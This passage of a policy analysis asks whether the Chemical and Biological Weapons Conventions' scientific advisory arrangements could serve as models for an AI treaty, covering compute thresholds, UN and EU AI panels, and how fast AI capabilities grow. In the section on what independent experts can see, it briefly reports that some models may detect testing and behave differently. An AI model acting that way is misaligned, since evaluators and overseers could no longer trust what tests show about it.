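It is unclear how much weight the estimate deserves. The group cited a 2018 study of 190,000 chemicals in which models averaged 87 percent accuracy across nine toxicity tests, compared with 81 percent reproducibility for the animal tests themselves. The study is much less informative about a small family of nerve agents with hardly any public data. The group found that such data was still scarce for the agents added to Schedule 1 in 2020. A government that disliked a proposed listing would therefore have good grounds to question the prediction.

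The map would also be one of the most sensitive documents the OPCW held, because it would list dangerous chemicals that inspectors do not look for. The OPCW would have to restrict access to it, but the government proposing a new listing and the governments judging the proposal would need to see at least part of it.

### Verification

Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, told the April meeting that AI and synthetic biology might make chemical warfare agents easier to produce, possibly in amounts below declaration thresholds. She questioned whether a system built on schedules could remain effective. Her staff had begun to explore risk-based inspections, but she said states parties did not agree on how to define risk or apply it.

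By September the subgroup on synthesis was less worried about the near term. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025) records the subgroup's members agreeing that automated laboratories were still largely confined to research and development. Making and handling toxic chemicals still required a lot of human expertise, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. In the final report, the group kept the point about research laboratories but put more emphasis on how companies are making such equipment cheaper to run and easier to operate remotely. The September judgement is now a year old and depends on how good the equipment was then, so the OPCW would need to check it regularly.

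The group's most concrete proposal on verification was an AI system to digitise the declarations that countries send the OPCW and extract the data, with experts checking every record. About 90 states parties send declarations, in any of six languages and at lengths from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, and some submissions are handwritten. Staff have to enter all of these by hand. The group's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use. That agency already uses AI to help digitise reports, on computers cut off from outside networks, and leaves all decisions to people.

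With searchable records, staff could more easily spot a shipment that the exporting and importing countries had declared differently. That would help, but AI cannot use these records to find a factory that no country has declared. Browne said that almost a third of states parties had not yet passed national legislation to enforce their obligations, which led to significant underreporting. She also said governments still disagreed about declaring chemicals made with living cells or enzymes, the question they first sent to the board in 1998.

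### Recommendations for the staff and for governments

The 16 recommendations fall into five areas:

| Area | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | Keep following AI and automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 4 | Work with developers, publishers and other organisations; keep a list of companies offering relevant tools; agree on warning signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Process declarations with AI; look for other uses in verification; evaluate models that help to identify chemicals |
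| Staff and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors in simulations; build a secure chatbot; study chemicals outside the schedules |
| Help for states parties | 2 | Run a training programme; pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still developing them |

Half of the recommendations, all those on verification and on staff and training, concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Only the proposal to pair countries names states parties as joint actors. The board's earlier advice to OPCW staff fared best, so the recommendations on the OPCW's own use of AI probably have the best prospects. Money may be the main obstacle. OPCW inspection staff told the group in April that budgets and confidentiality rules already limited their use of AI, drones and satellite images.

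The recommendations on misuse are weaker. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggested that the organisation contribute to certification standards and make companies more aware of the treaty. It also discussed safeguards that companies could adopt, such as checking who their customers are and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. The OPCW cannot make companies do any of this. Governments could make such checks compulsory in national law, but the group did not recommend that they do so.

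Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain that the group kept to science and left political considerations to the Director-General and states parties. This division of labour is proper, and it protected a group whose members came from countries with very different AI policies. It also means somebody else has to raise the question of compulsory safeguards.

Under the terms of reference, the board considers the group's findings, and recommendations then go to the Director-General. The board scheduled its next session for 5–8 May 2026. The terms also let the board and the Director-General decide whether the group should continue beyond its one-year mandate. The group argued that the subject is moving too fast for any single, time-limited assessment to be enough. Its first recommendation therefore offers several ways to continue the work, including smaller focus groups of the board and regular assessments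 by OPCW staff.

### Two days in Trieste

The Trieste exercise was a trial of the hybrid model described earlier. An online meeting in November 2023 stood in for the model's large open body. The smaller group met in person on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 observers invited to follow online, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. Both meetings were by invitation only and under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

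Three academics, from Hamburg, Pretoria and Birmingham, gave briefings. The participants discussed the briefings together, then split into two groups to consider how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. Before leaving, they accepted a preliminary version of the report as an accurate record. They did not try to make recommendations.

Participants concluded that AI tools produce digital outputs, so anyone who wants a biological agent still needs a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Participants considered the design of new proteins immediately relevant to the BWC because people could misuse it to create toxins. Some also worried that attention to AI might distract governments from older, more probable biological threats.

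The participants also had trouble applying the BWC to software. They saw AI as an enabling tool, which is harder to recognise as part of a weapon than a bomb is. They found it hard to say what a biological weapon would look like when research depends on such tools, and they left the question open.

### What the simulation showed about the mechanism

The simulation showed that a varied group of scientists can produce a readable common text on AI very quickly. Its vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, and its two rapporteurs, who helped record the discussion, came from Iran and Argentina. All five UN regional groups took part.

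Participants made no formal recommendations, but they stressed the need for continuous review of AI, suggested a plain introduction to the subject for states parties, and returned several times to the idea of a temporary working group on selected benefits and risks. These were in effect recommendations, and a rule against making them would have done little except make them harder to find, because experts find it hard to avoid giving advice.

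The division of labour between the two bodies worked less well. The organisers meant the November meeting to narrow the questions for Trieste, but the smaller group there raised many of the same issues and disagreements. The InterAcademy Partnership sees this as a sign that the subject is broad and complex. It could equally mean that two days were too short for the second group to get further than the first. In the draft BWC mechanism, the Reporting Committee would follow the larger Review Group in the same way, so governments could end up paying for a second meeting that only repeats the first.

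Participants listed AI's power to close gaps between rich and poor countries as a benefit, and its tendency to widen them as a risk. They noticed the apparent contradiction and explained that the discussion of benefits had considered access to the tools but not the cost of running them. A committee with a few more days could have asked which effect was likely to be larger, and in which countries.

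Participants also did not discuss who the advice was for, or how those people might use it, until shortly before they reviewed the draft report. The OPCW group, by contrast, had specific questions from the Director-General before it started.

The organisers judged that the exercise had successfully simulated both how an advisory body is convened and how it deliberates, and they gave much of the credit to the academies' networks and neutrality. That is a fair claim about what they tried, but they were judging their own exercise, and the conditions were about as easy as they could be. The organisers could invite anyone they liked, whereas under the draft mechanism states parties would have to appoint the committee by consensus. Participants only had to endorse the report informally, and no government had to accept the wording.

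It is encouraging that Iranian and American scientists took part, but their governments had not sent them to defend a position. The exercise therefore can't show how experts nominated by governments would behave when a finding embarrassed one of those governments. It also covered a single topic once, whereas the real committee would have to work year after year, through disputes unrelated to science.

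### Keeping up with AI

The academies moved much faster than the OPCW, largely because they needed no mandate. Their second meeting ended 15 weeks after the online one. A real BWC mechanism would need governments' consent at several steps, so it would probably take closer to the OPCW's 22 months, and perhaps longer.

Some of the Trieste findings were soon out of date. In February 2024 participants said that models could not reason their way to research questions and that design tools did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus, among the limits they listed. In April 2025 Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind told the OPCW group about models that could reason, form hypotheses and outperform experts on tests of scientific knowledge. By August 2026 the chair of the BWC Working Group was citing reports of people using AI to design new viruses. A government that relied on the Trieste list of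 limits today would be badly misled, although participants had expected some limits to weaken, and their points about laboratories, skilled staff and reliable data were not tied to any particular model.

The OPCW group started later and had the same problem. Iljazi said that meaningful improvements now came within weeks, between one model release and the next. The group held its last full meeting in September 2025, and its report came out six months later. The report partly made up for the delay by citing research published up to early 2026. Its conclusions about what particular systems can do still need checking against newer systems, but its advice on handling declarations or hiring specialists should last longer.

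### Developers, independence and consequences

Neither body could require an AI company to show it unpublished test results. The OPCW's inspectors have a right to enter declared chemical plants, but its scientific advisers depend on what companies choose to tell them. The OPCW group came closer to seeing such results, because Iljazi briefed its members on how her company assesses and reduces the risk of people using its models to develop chemical weapons. The OPCW summarises the approach and mentions well-known public benchmarks but gives no unpublished results, though members may have heard more. They discussed whether existing tests were good enough to identify new threats, which is hard for outsiders to judge without seeing the results. In Trieste, all three briefings came from university researchers.

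The OPCW group's ties to industry created possible conflicts of interest. Michael Kuiper, who also worked for Google DeepMind, led the subgroup on synthesis, which did much of the work on misuse. Another member's employer had helped to launch commercial software for planning syntheses. Without such members, who know things that academics may not, the group would probably have understood the technology less well. There is no evidence that any employer influenced the findings. But the group's advice on companies relied on voluntary cooperation, which companies would generally prefer, so a published statement of each member's interests would be useful.

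The academies, not governments, selected all the participants in Trieste. The two exercises also drew on overlapping groups of experts. Cédric Invernizzi of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, a vice-chair in Trieste, co-wrote a widely cited paper on the misuse of drug-discovery software, which the OPCW group used as evidence. Where the two bodies agree, their findings are therefore not fully independent.

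The two treaties differ most in how they follow up on advice. The OPCW group reported to a board and a Director-General who have staff, a budget and an established practice of replying to advice. Nobody was obliged to read the Trieste participants' report. In February 2024 they suggested a temporary working group on AI and biology, but more than two and a half years later the BWC still has no scientific body that could set one up.

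## Whether these arrangements are a model for tracking AI

Drafters of an AI agreement could borrow a good deal from the two conventions, such as a board of independent experts or a quick procedure for updating technical lists, but very few people seem to have suggested this. Writers on AI agreements mostly borrow the CWC's inspections, and they look to climate change for a model of scientific advice. The idea is still worth testing, because if an AI agreement contains a number or a technical term, someone will need to check whether it continues to make sense.

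### Who has proposed copying them

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements with lessons for AI, describes the OPCW's powers to carry out inspections, investigate alleged violations and cooperate on safe chemistry research. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions that BWC members discuss new science at review conferences, but it identifies the treaty's weakness as the lack of verification, which let the Soviet Union run a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

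Proposals for scientific advice on AI draw on other models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Commission on Frontier AI and looks to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its counterpart for biodiversity, and the scientists who assess the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also uses the IPCC as a reference point, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pairs it with the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, finds precedents ranging from civil aviation to particle physics and arms control, and reports that many writers think it would be wrong to copy any single institution.

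The IPCC is far better known than the OPCW's board, and it began work before governments had agreed on a climate treaty, which is roughly where they are with AI. These are sensible reasons to prefer it as a model, but it does not maintain a legal definition. An agreement that restricted some kinds of AI would need a body to maintain one, and the CWC's institutions have much more experience of doing so.

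### A draft treaty that revises its own thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed treatment of this problem. In it, governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that would stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They model the treaty's challenge inspections and parts of its dispute procedure on the CWC, but assign scientific review to the treaty's own technical staff.

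Nobody can safely test for the ability to destroy humanity, so the draft restricts the amount of computation that goes into training a model. It counts this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
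- Training with less than 10²² is free of controls.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10²³.

These numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as researchers find better methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On that trend, a developer could match it within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months. The draft also bans research into better methods. An effective ban would slow the trend, but the drafters expect that some progress could not be stopped.

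A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would keep the numerical limits current. It could test models that developers had trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits needed changing. The Director-General would normally propose a change, which any member of the treaty's Executive Council could veto. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and any member could veto that approval. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

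The urgent procedure would be much faster than anything in either convention, but a single government could bring back the old threshold on the 31st day. Under the CWC, by contrast, the other members could have outvoted Russia in 2019. Scher and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that no agreement could work without both leading AI powers. That argument is persuasive for two countries, but it becomes less so as the Council grows, because each new member would bring another veto.

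The draft also has the same technical body run the monitoring, propose the limits and judge whether those limits are out of date, which is an awkward combination. The body would know far more than an outside board, but the Council that can veto its proposals could also appoint and dismiss its Director-General. The OPCW's board depends on a Director-General too, but its members do not work for him and it publishes its advice.

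### Scientific bodies that already follow AI

Three bodies already review the science of AI for governments. The newest and most international is a United Nations body. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term.

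The second is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between that panel and the report is weaker evidence than agreement between entirely separate groups would be.

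The third advises the European Commission under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 68 requires its members to be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, they can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert.

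| Body | Members | Task | Access to developers' data | Power over definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW board | 25, whom the Director-General picks from government nominees | Advise him on science relevant to the CWC | None by right | Can recommend changes, which only a state party can propose |
| UN panel | 40, whom the General Assembly appoints | Summarise existing research each year without prescribing policy | None by right | None |
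| *International AI Safety Report* | More than 100 contributors under one chair | Summarise research on general-purpose AI and its risks | None by right | None |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60, whom the Commission selects | Advise the AI Office and alert it to risky models | Can ask the Commission to request information from a developer | Can prompt a decision on one model; the Commission can change the threshold |

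The UN panel most closely resembles the OPCW's board, and governments set it up quickly. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and according to Minkara the members' terms began on 12 February 2026. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, 309 days after the resolution. By contrast, BWC members decided in December 2022 to develop a science mechanism and still do not have one.

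Voting rules explain part of this difference. By February 2026 the United States opposed the panel. An American representative told the UN that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The General Assembly voted to appoint the members anyway, including two Americans. Under the BWC's consensus rule, the same objection would have blocked the appointments. The United States objected even though the panel can only advise, which suggests that making a body purely advisory will not satisfy every government.

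The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) does not need unanimity for its findings either, and describes its report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The panel can also issue short briefs on subjects of its choice between annual reports. Forman and colleagues want BWC experts to have similar freedom to take up new topics and offer advice without waiting for a request.

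However, the resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and considers military aspects of the malicious use of chemistry and biology outside its mandate. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems. An arms control treaty with the same limit would exclude much of what it is meant to control.

### The argument for copying the treaties

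Put together from its parts, the case for using the conventions as a model goes like this:

1. An AI agreement will contain definitions that go out of date.
2. Independent experts can tell when this has happened.
3. Governments act on what such experts tell them.
4. Experts and governments together can do this fast enough to keep up with AI.
5. An AI agreement should therefore have a standing board of experts and a regular review, as the conventions do or are trying to do.

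The record of the two treaties bears on all four premises, and it supports some of them much better than others.

### Which definitions go out of date

An AI rule could use a purpose test, for example by forbidding anyone to develop or use an AI system in order to make a chemical weapon, however the system worked. New technology would not put such a rule out of date, just as the CWC's ban always covered the Salisbury nerve agent. A compute threshold is more like the schedules. Inspectors can check it without having to establish anyone's intent, but it goes out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also builds its controls around such a threshold, so the comparison with the schedules applies to the AI treaties that people are actually drafting.

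Governments could avoid the problem by relying on purpose alone, but this would not work for some of the risks. Chlorine becomes a weapon only if someone chooses to use it as one, whereas Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about an AI system that causes a catastrophe against its developer's wishes, and they want to stop people from building one by accident. A company with peaceful intentions would pass a purpose test and could still build such a system. The test is much more useful if the main worry is that criminals or hostile governments will misuse AI.

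Their draft is structured rather like the CWC. It has a general ban on superintelligence, numerical limits that help inspectors decide where to look, and possible exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, which resemble the CWC's permitted purposes. But quantity matters more in the draft than in the conventions, where it only helps to test a claimed purpose. Under the draft, unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", whatever the developer intended. The EU's AI Act is milder, because a developer above its threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

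An agreement could also define the restricted systems by what they can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It may work better for specialised tools that already exist. UNIDIR describes a project at RAND, an American research organisation, that places AI tools for biology on a graded scale of risk, to flag dangerous abilities early without restricting all research. Such a definition would not become looser as training got cheaper, but experts would have to keep replacing the tests it relies on.

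### What independent experts can see

The OPCW's board followed published drug research well but had too little information to judge the Novichok agents. On this record, independent experts can tell when a definition is becoming outdated if the evidence is public or someone gives it to them.

AI researchers publish far more than designers of nerve agents do, so outsiders can follow the general direction of AI research well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Outsiders can tell from these scores, without access to a company's files, that a rule based on the earlier ones would be obsolete.

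Establishing what a particular model can do is harder. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer show which of them is more capable. Some models have memorised published answers, and some may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. According to the panel, companies design most safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Leading developers have started to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

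A board with no right to such evidence would be in the same position as the OPCW's board in 2011. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments would have to give the technical body access to all the code and data before any training run above 10²² operations, and the body could ask for copies of the model at intervals during training. The EU's panel has a weaker power, since it can only ask the Commission to demand information. The second premise is therefore much easier to defend for a body with access than for the UN panel, whose mandate is to summarise existing research.

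### Whether governments act on the advice

Governments have a poor record of acting on the board's advice, as the long wait for a decision on fermentation shows. They did update the schedules after the Salisbury attack, but the board's advice was only one of several reasons.

Supporters of the model could reply that advice works when it reaches somebody who already has the power to act on it. The readiness of OPCW staff to follow the board's advice fits this view, as does the design of the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a fixed period, normally three months, so no single government can block it. This is quite close to the CWC's simplified change procedure, except that the Commission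 can act without waiting for a government to propose a change.

But the EU could do this because its members had already given the Commission a great deal of authority. Most governments have given no international body comparable authority, and the American objection to the UN panel suggests that some would object if asked to. The UN's arrangements leave decisions entirely to governments. The panel presents its annual report at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days whose co-chairs write a summary. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments to find "common understandings on priority areas". Nobody has to reply to the panel's findings, and the lack of such a requirement has also weakened the OPCW's board.

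The third premise is therefore false as a general claim about governments, but officials with delegated authority often do act on expert advice, especially if they must respond by a deadline.

### The Novichok delay on an AI timescale

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* records the common objection that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months.

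The Novichok listing took 826 days, or about 27 months. At one doubling every four months, that is 6.8 doublings, a factor of about 110. Other intervals give these results:

| Interval | Length | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent change in the draft AI treaty, before it needs approval | 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Scientific work during the Novichok listing | 160 days | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
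| One annual report | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| The whole Novichok listing | 826 days | 110 times | 15 times |
| One review conference cycle | 5 years | 32,768 times | 380 times |

Suppose the best AI systems can complete a one-hour task when a government first asks for a rule change. By the end of a process as slow as the Novichok listing, they could complete a 110-hour task, nearly three weeks of full-time work. After five years, they could complete a 32,768-hour task, about 16 years of full-time work. With the slower doubling time, the five-year figure would be 380 hours, a little over nine weeks.

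The five-year figures are not forecasts, because the trend may slow down, and nobody can currently measure anything close to 16 years. METR, the organisation behind the best-known measurements of this kind, warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and its main series counts a system as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, so the results provide little evidence about laboratory skills and do not directly measure danger. They also cannot show that a legal definition is out of date, since a ban on using AI to make chemical weapons would apply equally well after 15 doublings.

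The calculation does show how different AI systems might be by the time governments act on a report about them. The Novichok agents, by contrast, were as toxic in June 2020 as they had been in March 2018, so the entries that governments adopted still described the right chemicals. An AI rule that took as long could be out of date when it took effect.

For a compute threshold, the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability is a more direct measure than task length. If that computation drops to a third every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations left unchanged for 826 days would end up permitting models as capable as those that needed about 12 times as much at the start. That is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. After five years the factor would be 243. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one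 invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement by itself.

On these numbers, a review every five years is far too slow for a threshold. An annual review might be acceptable if the limit included a safety margin, and Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to provide one. Political and procedural delays would be a bigger obstacle than the scientists' work, since they account for most of the growth over the whole Novichok listing. AI experts have also begun to publish more often than once a year. The *International AI Safety Report* had two shorter updates in late 2025, and the UN panel intends to update its findings during the year. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Its preliminary findings should help until then, but those on specific models will need checking.

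Infrequent reports are also less of a problem for advice on subjects that change slowly, such as governments' shortage of people who can test AI systems or the difficulty of comparing incident reports from different countries.

### How far AI differs from chemistry and biology

Even a quick, well-informed board would face conditions that the conventions' experts do not, because private companies hold most of the evidence about AI. The UN panel reports that 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, where firms decide which data to train on and when a model is safe to release. Companies have commercial reasons to keep test results secret, and publishing some results could help an attacker.

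Yet the chemical industry is also private, and OPCW inspectors visit its plants under rules that protect trade secrets. Evidence about AI may be easier to get in one respect, because a government can pass a law that forces a company to open its files, whereas no one could force a government to reveal a secret weapons programme. But very few governments are in a position to do this. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models that the panel counts for 2025, so a scientific board for an AI treaty would depend on the cooperation of those two governments.

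A more basic difference is that AI has no agreed ban. When OPCW experts study a new way of making chemicals, they can ask what it means for a prohibition that 193 countries have accepted. The UN panel has no such standard. Its preliminary report covers subjects from crop forecasts and children's toys to cyberattacks, which makes it hard for governments to know which findings require a decision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

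One reply is that scientific agreement can come first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. They recommend several complementary reports on AI, with authors from different countries, because governments have different priorities. This is a good argument for the UN panel but a poor one for copying the conventions, whose members agreed on a ban before they had any scientific review. It supports starting with scientific review, as governments did with the IPCC, and adding something like the OPCW's board once there is a text for it to maintain.

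AI's abilities are also very general. A model that becomes better at planning can help a hospital, a software company and a poisoner, so experts cannot easily sort improvements into harmless and dangerous ones. Many chemicals have several uses too, but inspectors can learn more from a stock of chemicals than from a copy of a program. Companies also let anyone download and alter some models. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, even if the rules change, or see what people use them for.

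Because AI's abilities are so general, it may be better to review AI separately in each field where it could cause harm than to ask one board to follow all of it. Supporters of this approach expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions. One practical advantage is that members of a treaty that already contains a ban can ask their experts how AI affects that ban, which is a much narrower question than how AI affects the world. The OPCW's working group studied the narrower question for chemical weapons in 2025.
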